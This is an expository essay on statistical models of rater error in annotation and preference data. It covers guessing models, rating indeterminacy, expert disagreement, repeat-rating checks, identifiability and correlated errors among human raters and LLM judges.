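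There are reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a severe rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount and changed the ranking little. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each system, because they could not estimate a joint one. Adding the same number to every θ and every ρ leaves a Rasch model's predictions unchanged, so quality estimates from separate fits are comparable only if the fits share a zero point. Many summaries also had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that raters differ in severity than that the original ranking was wrong.

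### Dividing errors by source

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a general framework for these patterns. They write the rating that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true label, βⱼ is error that comes from the item, ρᵢ is the annotator's stable tendency to err, and σᵢⱼₜ is situational error, such as a lapse due to tiredness. For categories, they apply the same sum to the log-odds of a correct label. In these terms, the guessing model with interchangeable raters puts all error into the situational part.

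They tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had labelled for whether one sentence implied the other. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether their own and each other's labels and explanations were valid. When errors were defined as departures from the consensus label, the log-odds of an error had a standard deviation of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. A typical error rate was 18%. It would be 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average and 10% for an item one standard deviation easier. For an annotator one standard deviation less reliable than average it would be 23%, and for one who was more reliable by the same amount, 14%.

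How much of the variation lies between items and how much between annotators depends on how error is defined. When an error meant a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected, the standard deviation was only 0.05 between items but 1.19 between annotators. Chew and colleagues therefore allow each annotator a personal true label, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how that person interprets the item. They also found that some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more readily than other pairs did, even after accounting for how strict each annotator was. This could reflect different valid readings, but they note that shared shortcuts or training could produce the same pattern.

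Four annotators are too few to estimate differences between people very precisely. Situational errors are also hard to isolate, because the model's term for occasions seems to measure a shift shared by everyone in a round. One tired person's lapse would instead be counted in the ordinary randomness that the model assumes for every label. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that all errors are situational, but it does not measure how many ratings were random.

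### The guessing model's reply

A defender of the guessing model can accept that real errors have patterns but doubt that an analyst has enough data to estimate them. Suppose three raters score 100 responses, ten of which are truly 5s. Each rater's row for class 5 depends on only ten ratings. If a rater gives one of the ten a 4, the estimated rate of that error is 10%. Even if the analyst knows which responses are 5s, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The simplest guessing model uses all 300 ratings to estimate a single accuracy. In the Phrase Detectives game, half the players gave 13 labels or fewer, while each player's Dawid-Skene table would have 12 parameters with four classes.

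The predictive tests by Paun and colleagues partly support this defence. MACE predicted new labels better than Dawid-Skene on word meanings, the smallest dataset (−0.70 per item compared with −1.19), but worse on the game data, the largest (−3.52 compared with −2.99). However, hierarchical Dawid-Skene predicted better than MACE on all four datasets. An analyst can therefore avoid overfitting by sharing information between raters, without assuming that errors are random draws.

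Sharing information in this way requires a record of who gave each rating. Without one, an analyst can't estimate anyone's severity and must choose between a single table with 20 parameters and a guessing model with five. Both models also need estimates of the class shares. The guessing model's result is also easier to explain. A manager can understand "about 60% of these ratings reflect the response" more quickly than a table of 25 probabilities. But the 60% figure is misleading if most of the other 40% are near misses.

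The guessing model's simplicity is less of a problem for preference labels than for scores. A rater choosing the better of two responses has no neighbouring categories to confuse, and any severity they apply equally to both responses cancels out. However, raters can still differ in accuracy, and a guessing model that uses the same accuracy for every pair would not account for how close the two responses are in quality, which is the only source of disagreement in the Bradley-Terry model.

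## The view that many items have no single correct rating

Guessing models and models of patterned errors describe rater mistakes differently, but nearly all of them give each item one true class. That suits a tumour, which is malignant or benign, better than it suits a chatbot's joke about a politician. People can rate the joke differently without anyone guessing or making a mistake. One person may call it harmful because they value respect for public office, and another may call it harmless because they care more about free speech. Two people with the same values may take "harmful" to mean different things, and someone else may think either rating is reasonable.

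### How a minority view becomes a random rating

Suppose people judge whether responses are helpful. To 70% of these people, "helpful" means informative, and to the other 30% it means emotionally supportive. Everyone reads carefully and applies their own meaning without error. Half the responses are informative and half are supportive, and the two qualities are statistically independent.

| Response (25% of each kind) | Information raters | Support raters | Chance that a random rater says "good" |
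|---|---|---|---|
| Informative and supportive | good | good | 1.0 |
| Informative only | good | not good | 0.7 |
| Supportive only | not good | good | 0.3 |
| Neither | not good | not good | 0.0 |

A single rating is "good" half the time, two randomly chosen raters both say "good" on 39.5% of responses, and three do on 34.25%. Schuster's three-rater formula gives D = 0.145, B = 0 and an accuracy of √(4 × 0.145) = 0.76. Nobody guessed, but the fitted model treats 24% of the ratings as random and still matches the expected counts exactly.

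The minority fares worse if the analyst knows who gave each rating. Suppose a fixed panel has seven information raters and three support raters, and the analyst fits a separate accuracy for each person. The best-fitting true class is whether a response is informative, because the seven always agree with one another. A support rater says "good" to half of the informative responses and half of the others, so their estimated accuracy is zero, the same as that of the player who confessed to spamming in the Phrase Detectives game. This example assumes that the two meanings of "good" are completely unrelated, which is an extreme case. If they led to the same answer on 80% of responses, the three support raters would each have an accuracy of 0.6, and the model would still treat 40% of their ratings as random. With seven support raters and three information raters, the result would be reversed.

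An analyst with many ratings per item could notice the problem. With ten randomly chosen raters, the number of "good" ratings per item would cluster at 0, around 3, around 7 and at 10, and a two-class model cannot reproduce four clusters. A four-class model could, but it would not show whether the middle clusters came from divided opinion or from hard items. Few preference datasets have enough raters per item to reveal the clusters.

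### When one person accepts several ratings

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study disagreement that arises from *rating indeterminacy*, where a single rater considers more than one rating correct because the item lacks context or the criterion has no exact definition. For example, "You people never learn" may be toxic or affectionate, depending on who says it to whom. Most projects use *forced choice*, which requires raters to pick one option, so the dataset doesn't record the other rating they would have accepted.

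The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, which contains every rating that could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are "yes", "no" and both. Guerdan and colleagues connect the two formats with a table that gives, for each response set, the probability that a person picks each rating when allowed only one. In the invented example below, people who accept both ratings pick each one equally often.

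| Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Choose "toxic" if forced | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 55% | 100% |

The forced choices are the same in every row. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone don't determine the response sets unless the scale has a separate option for each possible set, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers are reasonable. A guessing model would treat raters who accept both answers as guessers. Their choices are arbitrary, but adding an answer option would reduce the arbitrariness, while using more careful raters would not.

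This matters when a company selects an automated judge by its agreement with people. A judge could treat the same ratings as acceptable as people do and still score badly because it picks differently when an item has several acceptable ratings. A company that filters toxic comments may want to remove everything that most people could reasonably call toxic, and requiring raters to pick a single rating doesn't identify those comments.

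To see how often this leads to a poor choice of judge, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial language models on 11 tasks, including ratings of toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They sampled each model ten times per item, both with forced choice and with response sets. The models differed widely in how they resolved undecided cases. On one fluency task, the estimated probability that a model would also accept the positive option after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the models were instead compared on filtering decisions based on response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

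The 30% figure is a worst case and depends on simulated raters. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed human response sets under a range of assumptions, using the values they had estimated for the models. They also assumed that people resolve undecided cases in the same way for every item in a task. The proof that forced choices lose information doesn't depend on simulation, but we don't know how often real raters accept several answers. A company could find out by collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small sample of items. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as having response sets for every item. Where only forced choices exist, comparing the full distributions of human and automated ratings usually works better than comparing majority labels.

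### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, studied disagreement among raters whose training might be expected to prevent it. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They did not know which of four models had written each response. After a 90-minute session practising with the scales, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The table gives the intraclass correlations, where values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

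| Criterion | Single rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and never seek help. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user. On "boundaries", C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Almost none did, so C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A was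 satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and scored the same responses 3, 4 or 5.

If A gives a response 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which represents neither standard. A statistical correction for severity would do little better, because it would treat C's rule as a tendency to mark low. Choosing between the two standards means deciding what a chatbot should disclose, and more ratings will not settle that. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical approach in advance and keeping the ratings from each approach separate.

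The interviews explain the scores on boundaries convincingly, but the statistics are weaker evidence of opposed philosophies than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They note that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so C's score depended little on A's. They also interpret the negative Krippendorff's alpha on this criterion as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but it comes from the gap between the raters' usual scores. The intraclass correlation is positive, so on average their scores rose and fell together slightly.

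The claim that C was consistently the strictest may also rest on a misread scale. Jafari and colleagues support it by noting that C gave the highest scores for harm, which they interpret as seeing the most danger. But they describe 5 as the best score on every criterion, and if that includes harm, C considered the responses safer than the other raters did.

The three psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicidal thoughts than about those on ADHD (an average deviation of 0.60 points compared with 0.46). This is worrying for anyone who trains a safety filter on such labels. Still, three people trained in the United States cannot represent psychiatry, and Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from clinical principles and how much from scores that the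 same person would have changed a week later.

### From no opinion to a stable preference

The opposite concern is that some people have no view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues start from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were barely related on several issues. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer only to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*.

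Ghafouri and colleagues place preference labels on a spectrum. Non-attitudes are at one end and contain no information about a person's values. *Constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important, contain some. Stable preferences, which stay the same when the day or the wording changes, are at the other end. A separate category covers failures of the rating process, such as misunderstanding the scale.

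The "no opinion" end of this spectrum supports the guessing model. In the formal version, a person's preference on an item is 0, 1 or absent, and any answer given without a preference is noise. This is the guessing model with a personal opinion in place of a shared true class. Constructed preferences fit less well. If someone chooses response A on 75% of occasions, Ghafouri and colleagues would often accept this as a weak preference for A. Under a guessing model with even guesses, the same record would mean that the person knew the answer half the time and guessed at random otherwise.

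They propose four checks to locate a label on the spectrum:

| What the researcher changes | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|
| The day on which a person rates the same item | No opinion |
| The wording of the item, but not its meaning | A preference constructed on the spot |
| The order of the two responses | Choosing with little effort |
| The item, while testing the same underlying value | No coherent position |

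For the first check, they examined the 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM, including the "Hello" exchange, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings or thanks as non-attitudes, but this was almost inevitable because the classification depended partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. In a broader count, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items received conflicting scores. This overstates the problem, because only 65 of the 136 had essentially the same response, and people may reasonably score different responses differently.

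For the second check they used three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Within these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average scores for these two prompts were 80 and 65. This 15-point gap suggests that many raters saw a real difference between the prompts, so not all of the inconsistency is arbitrary.

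Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's harmful-or-harmless classification for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the labels stricter as well as less noisy.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's scores on each theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's scores. A high ratio counts as inconsistency, but someone who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones on the same theme would also get a high ratio. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat such distinctions as correct, for instance when a person rates a graphic account of animal cruelty as more harmful than a milder one.

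In simulated panels of five raters, described in an appendix, majority labels changed for 17 prompts when the raters came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The paper reports no comparison with a half chosen at random, which would also have changed some labels. The 18.6% is therefore good evidence that the choice of raters affects safety labels, but not that the discarded ratings were random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing those ratings would improve a reward model.

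### Asking the same person twice

A defender of the guessing model can reply that repeated ratings separate stable disagreement from randomness. In the example of the information and support raters, two randomly chosen people agree on 79% of responses, but each person would always agree with their own earlier ratings. When people agree with themselves more often than with each other, as in the footrot study, the gap points to stable personal differences.

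To put a number on this, suppose that each person gives their real opinion with probability h and otherwise tosses a coin, independently on each occasion. Let R be the rate at which people repeat their own yes-or-no answers, B the rate at which two people agree, and G the rate at which two people's real opinions match. Then

R = (1 + h²) / 2

B = 1/2 + h²(G − 1/2)

If R = 0.82 and B = 0.70, then h = 0.8 and G = 0.81. About 20% of the ratings are random, and two people giving their real opinions would still disagree on 19% of items. An analyst who knew only that people agreed with each other 70% of the time, and assumed each item had one true class, would estimate that 37% of ratings were random.

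As with kappa, these figures depend on whether each person's random ratings fall on the same items each time. If they do, an R of 0.82 means 36% of ratings are random. This assumption fits non-attitudes better, since someone with no opinion about a greeting today will probably have none next week.

The test is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items, so that people don't just remember their answers. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough for a reliable score, which seems optimistic. For a person who repeats 80% of their answers, 20 repeats give a standard error of 9 percentage points. That many repeats may identify someone who answers at random, but they cannot rank ordinary raters.

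Repeated answers can also be misleading in both directions. Someone who always picks the first response without reading will be perfectly consistent if the order stays the same. C would probably repeat the 2s for boundaries too, but a score that hardly varies gives little information about which response is better. Someone who accepts both answers, however, may pick a different one each time and look like a guesser. Only asking for all the ratings they find acceptable would reveal the difference.

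Consistency also does not show why two people differ. A stable gap between their ratings could come from differences in values or strictness, a misconception, or different meanings of "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect differences in meaning, because each person applies their own meaning consistently. Researchers can find these differences by interviewing raters, or by testing whether groups that otherwise rate alike diverge on particular items.

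### When a rater's state changes

A rater's mood or exhaustion could also affect the test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share f of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the supportive response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would otherwise split raters evenly splits 53% to 47% in favour of the supportive response.

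Collecting more labels would not remove this shift. Raters at one company may share long hours, low pay and upsetting material, so their moods may push their ratings in the same direction rather than tending to cancel out as random ratings do. Shared conditions also make their labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, their labels give about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

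Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that this happens to preference raters. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material. Their values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative.

If they are right, the timing of repeated ratings matters. Two ratings from the same exhausting shift would agree, so the effect of exhaustion would look like a stable preference. If the second rating followed a week's rest, some answers would change, and the changes would look like guesses. A researcher could repeat some items within a session and others after a break, then check the direction of the changes. Random answers should switch towards the supportive response about as often as away from it, whereas recovery from strain should mostly move answers away from it. This check requires records of who gave each rating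 and when. Timestamps are often available, but rater identities are sometimes missing, and records of breaks, workload and earlier exposure to upsetting material usually are.

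## Whether accuracy can be estimated without knowing the truth

The guessing model can fit ratings perfectly and still describe the raters wrongly, as it did with the invented raters who never guessed but were often off by one category. Statisticians call a parameter *identifiable* if only one value of it could produce the data expected from an unlimited number of items. If raters behave as the model assumes, three ratings per item are generally enough to identify accuracy. The dispute is about raters who behave differently, which may be impossible to detect from the ratings.

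### Counting what the ratings can determine

Three interchangeable raters supply three frequencies that can vary freely, enough to match the two-category model's three parameters (t, a and p). Two raters supply only two. In the earlier example with t = 0.3, a = 0.6 and p = 0.5, two raters both say 1 on 22% of responses, both say 0 on 46%, and split on 32%. Other parameters give exactly the same percentages:

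| Share good (t) | Accuracy (a) | Guesses that are "good" (p) | Two raters both say 1 | Three raters all say 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 22% | 15.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 22% | 14.1% |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 22% | 17.2% |

Any accuracy between 0.55 and 0.74 would fit these two raters. A third rating separates the rows, as the last column shows.

If raters differ in accuracy, the analyst can use the frequency of each combination of their labels. With two classes, J raters give 2ᴶ − 1 free frequencies, and the model has 2J + 1 parameters: a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater, plus the share of items in class 1. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, counts three frequencies and five parameters for two raters. Three raters give seven frequencies for seven parameters, leaving none to check the model. Four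 raters give 15 frequencies for nine parameters.

Two raters can be enough if they rate two batches with different shares of good items and make errors at the same rates in both. Each batch supplies three frequencies, which gives six in total to estimate six parameters, but the estimates can still be imprecise. Spencer describes an application to 411 American burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s, with each crime as one batch, in which the judge had reported what verdict he or she would have given. The estimated chance that a judge would convict an innocent defendant was 0.000, with a standard error of 0.399, so the ratings provided almost no information about it.

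### When there is nothing to separate

If a = 0, good and bad responses receive 1s at the same rate, so even unlimited ratings can't determine t. They also can't determine the raters' accuracy if every item belongs to one class. Suppose all the responses are good and 80% of ratings are 1s. The raters may know the answer 60% of the time and toss coins otherwise, or they may know nothing and say "good" 80% of the time. Schuster's formula gives no answer when a = 0 or when all items belong to one class, because D is zero in both cases.

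Estimates get worse well before accuracy reaches zero. In *From Stochasticity to Signal*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge whether answers to 250 problems were correct, ten times each under three prompts. They compared the fitted results with human labels not used in the fitting. Their "acceptance gap" is the rate at which a model accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones, which is the same quantity as *a*.

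When the gap was above 0.8, the fitted model ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 96% of the time. This fell to 85% for gaps between 0.5 and 0.8, and to 70% for gaps between 0.2 and 0.5. For one judge with a gap of 0.09, it was 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Martinez therefore recommend estimating the gap from a small labelled sample before relying on a model fitted without labels.

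### The mirror solution

Swapping the two classes gives a second solution that fits the ratings equally well. In the example, 30% of responses are good, and raters give 1s to 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The ratings would look identical if 70% were good and raters gave 1s to 20% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Accuracy would then be −0.6. Adding raters or items cannot rule out the second solution, so the analyst has to assume that raters are right more often than chance.

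The guessing model does so by requiring a to be at least zero. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, impose the restriction on each rater separately, so no rater can be less accurate than random guessing. Under this restriction, someone who reads the scale upside down looks like someone who guesses, even though their reversed ratings would stand out against those of the other raters.

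The assumption can also be false for a whole group. In seven of Zhang and Martinez's 42 combinations of model, prompt and problem set, the judges accepted incorrect answers at least as often as correct ones. All seven involved the harder problems and a prompt without the reference answer. Fitting the model then gave the wrong solution, which ranked answers worse than chance. Human judges could fail in the same way on questions where the popular answer is a misconception.

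### Guessing independently or on the same items

Conditional independence is harder to defend than the assumption that raters beat chance. Suppose that half of all responses are good, guesses are coin tosses, and any two raters from the same group agree 74.5% of the time. This could happen in a group where each rater independently recognises the quality of 70% of responses and guesses on the rest. It could also happen in a group where all raters recognise the quality of the same 49% and guess on the rest.

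| | Independent guessing | Guessing on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (a) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Share correct | 85% | 74.5% |
| Two raters agree | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Three raters all agree | 61.75% | 61.75% |
| Four raters all agree | 52.3% | 55.4% |
| Four raters split three to one | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| Four raters split two to two | 9.8% | 19.1% |
| Majority of three is correct | 93.9% | 74.5% |

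Kappa is 0.49 for both groups, and no amount of data from two or three raters would distinguish them, but data from four raters can. An analyst who compared only how often all four agree would need about 2,000 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing how often they split two against two takes only about 100 items, because such splits are nearly twice as common in the second group.

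The difference matters to anyone paying for extra ratings. If raters guess independently, two who know the answer can outvote one who doesn't, and a majority of three is right 93.9% of the time. If they guess on the same items, a majority of three is no more accurate than a single rater. The company then pays three times as much for labels that are still 74.5% correct, and it can't detect the problem from how often its raters agree.

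### How many ratings correlated raters need

Zhang and Martinez extend the model to cases between these extremes. Each item has its own probability of receiving a 1, and within each class these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The more these probabilities vary within a class, the higher the correlation ρ between two ratings of the same item. ρ ranges from zero, where ratings are independent given the item's class, to one, where every rater gives an item the same rating. For the group that guesses on the same items, ρ is about 0.33.

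They prove how many ratings per item identify the parameters, assuming that a is above zero:

| What the analyst knows about ρ | Ratings per item |
|---|---|
| It is zero, or has some other known value | Three are enough |
| Nothing | Three are too few, four may not be enough, and five are enough for almost all parameter values |

Three ratings are not enough in the second row because they supply only three frequencies for four parameters. Four ratings supply four frequencies, but this doesn't guarantee a unique solution. In Zhang and Martinez's counterexample, four ratings give exactly the same expected data whether half the items are in class 1, with accuracy 0.75 and ρ = 0.5, or a quarter are, with accuracy 0.56 and ρ = 0.71.

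A fifth rating separates these two cases in theory, but the probability of any particular count differs between them by at most about 0.0001, so an analyst would need millions of items to tell them apart. The theorem describes what unlimited data could determine, and real datasets can determine far less.

Simulations show what happens to an analyst who ignores the correlation. Zhang and Martinez generated 250 items at a time, with a true accuracy of 0.75, and repeated this 250 times for each setting. They report the bias in the two error rates added together, which is 1 − a, so it converts directly into an average estimate of accuracy:

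| Model and ratings per item | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes independence, three ratings | 0.753 | 0.804 | 0.870 | 0.935 | 0.975 |
| Assumes independence, ten ratings | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.837 | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Estimates ρ, five ratings | 0.750 | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.865 | 0.949 |
| Estimates ρ, ten ratings | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.766 | 0.850 | 0.937 |

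When ratings are correlated, many items receive all 0s or all 1s. A model that assumes independence can fit this pattern only by estimating that raters are almost perfectly accurate. Estimating the correlation, ρ, removes most of the bias when the correlation is moderate but much less when it is high, even with ten ratings.

The language models in the experiment were at the bad end of this range. On the easier problem set, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones. The statistical model that assumed independence overstated accuracy in all 42 combinations, by a median of 0.31.

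The theorem applies to people too, because it depends only on the counts of 1s. The measured correlations don't apply to people, because ten runs of one language model are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people with different knowledge and habits. Still, people find some items harder than others, and the dental X-rays discussed earlier had fewer split votes than independence predicts. The beta distribution may also suit people poorly, because Grove's textbook cases would form a separate cluster from the items that people guess, and a smooth curve may not represent both clusters well.

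Han and colleagues fitted several models to the ratings of those X-rays and to the crowdworkers' sentence judgements. The model that predicted both best let items vary in difficulty and in how sharply they separate good raters from poor ones. Adding a separate guessing probability for each item made the X-ray predictions slightly worse, and Han and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the extra complexity. Five ratings per X-ray provide little information about how people guess on any particular one.

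### Sentences labelled as if by coin flips

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010), in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, looked for items on which everyone guesses. They took 800 sentence pairs from a language-processing benchmark and asked crowdworkers whether the first sentence implied the second. They collected 20 answers per pair from a total of 441 people and randomly split each pair's answers into two sets of ten.

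A model with two classes fitted the first set badly. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures the gap between predicted and observed counts, was 73.7, when anything above 14.1 is grounds for rejection. A model with three classes fitted well:

| Class | Number of pairs | Chance that a rater says "implied" |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly not implied | 343 | 20% |
| Hard | 159 | 55% |
| Clearly implied | 298 | 89% |

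The same three-class model also matched the second set of ten without refitting. About 20% of the pairs therefore received answers close to coin flips. Raters also made mistakes on the clear pairs, so the data combine the two kinds of guessing. The rejected two-class model implies an accuracy of 0.63, while the three-class model gives an average accuracy of about 0.56 if raters knew nothing about the hard pairs.

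Differences between raters do not easily explain the extra class. If each pair gets ten raters drawn at random, careful and careless raters average out, and the number of "implied" answers within a class still follows a binomial distribution. But the type of rater did affect the results. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman originally collected the answers in two batches, then mixed them because a three-class model that fitted one batch failed on the other. The model also failed on an earlier set of answers to the same 800 pairs, but fitted acceptably once they assumed that about a fifth of those raters ignored the sentences and said "implied" 74% of the time.

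An even split on a hard pair is difficult to interpret. In one pair, the text called Saudi Arabia the world's biggest oil producer, and the raters had to say whether it followed that the country was the biggest exporter. Someone who says no may have noticed that a country can consume much of its own oil, and someone who says yes may think the inference likely enough. An analyst cannot tell from the counts whether the raters were evenly divided between strict and lenient readers or were guessing at random, and would again need repeated answers from the same people.

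### When raters share a mistake

Estimated accuracy is too high when raters don't know the answers to the same items and guess. Raters can also share a false belief, like those who all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia.

Spencer builds on a 1988 proof by Uebersax to show which way this error goes. Suppose that ratings depend on the correct answer only through the class that the model finds. Let v be the share of items with correct answer 1 that fall in class 1, minus the share of items with correct answer 0 that do. A little algebra then gives

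accuracy against the correct answer = a × v

Since v cannot exceed 1, the model's estimate of accuracy is never too low, apart from sampling error. For example, if a is 0.7 and the class matches the correct answer for 90% of items of each kind, v is 0.8 and the real accuracy is 0.56. Spencer shows that the rule can fail when the model also uses other information about the items, such as the strength of evidence in a trial.

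The size of the error can be large. Spencer reports data on 666 people who took three hearing tests and a more reliable reference test. Subtracting the two error rates from one gives the accuracies:

| Hearing test | According to the latent-class model | According to the reference test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The second column is roughly 0.4 times the first for all three tests. The formula predicts this if the tests share a class that is only loosely related to hearing impairment. Without the reference test, an analyst would have thought the tests were more than twice as accurate as they were.

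In another example, 954 graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade, and researchers checked the answers against university records. The latent-class model estimated that the first question missed 2% of people with poor grades. The records showed that it missed 26%, presumably because people who forgot or concealed a grade on one question did so on another. The model correctly identified the worst question, which missed 59% (estimated at 45%). Such models may therefore be more useful for comparing raters than for measuring their accuracy, provided that the raters share the same mistakes to the same extent.

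Adding more raters does not solve this problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a panel can keep making errors however large it is, even if every judge is better than chance. Suppose that 90% of the judges say "good" on three-quarters of good responses, but on the other quarter something misleads them together and only 10% do. On bad responses, each judge independently says "good" 30% of the time. Every judge is then right 70% of the time on both kinds of response. Someone who combines the votes as if they were independent will misclassify a quarter of the good responses, and will be more confident in those errors with 1,000 judges than with ten.

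An analyst who knew how the judges behave could do better, because a large panel never gives a bad response only 10% "good" votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues use differences of this kind to combine votes from ten language models, and report better results than standard methods on three tasks. Their approach works only if shared mistakes leave a distinctive pattern. If 10% of judges also said "good" to bad responses, an analyst could not use the votes to tell the misleading cases from ordinary bad responses.

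### Checks on the fitted model

The easiest check is to compare the fitted model's predictions with the observed ratings, but it requires at least four ratings per item and can still miss a problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 datasets in which the same patients took four tests, and the first two tests tended to miss the disease in the same patients. It then fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. The overall checks detected a poor fit in 65% to 74% of cases, depending on the method. The model typically overstated the sensitivity of the two correlated tests by about 0.09, and sometimes by as much as 0.40.

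The checks were much worse at finding the cause. Plots of the unexplained correlation between tests pointed to the correct pair 12% of the time and to the two unrelated tests 65% of the time. This is probably because the model treats agreement between the correlated tests as evidence of disease, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained. A manager who used such a plot to find raters who copy each other could easily accuse the wrong people.

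Analysts sometimes respond to a poor fit by adding terms for the dependence. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, the most common methods either add a term for particular combinations of tests or give each patient an unobserved trait that affects several results. But the ratings can support only a few extra parameters. Four raters form six pairs, and a separate term for each pair in each class would raise the number of parameters from nine to 21. Only 15 frequencies are available to determine them. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that such a model has no unique solution.

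Qing's test for the number of classes could in principle detect a third class of hard items, but its guarantees assume that the analyst can assign every item to its class almost without error. That is unrealistic with three or four ratings per item.

Gold items, whose correct answers are already known, can rule out the mirror solution, which ratings alone cannot do. They show directly how often raters say 1 in each class. With 100 gold items, half of them good, a single rater whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 would have an estimated accuracy of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.08.

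Gold items also show whether raters make mistakes on the same items. If two raters each say 1 on 80% of the good gold items, and they are independent, both should say 1 on 64% of them. If both say 1 on 72%, the correlation is (0.72 − 0.64) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5. By Zhang and Martinez's theorem, three ratings are then enough for the remaining items, as long as the correlation is the same on those items.

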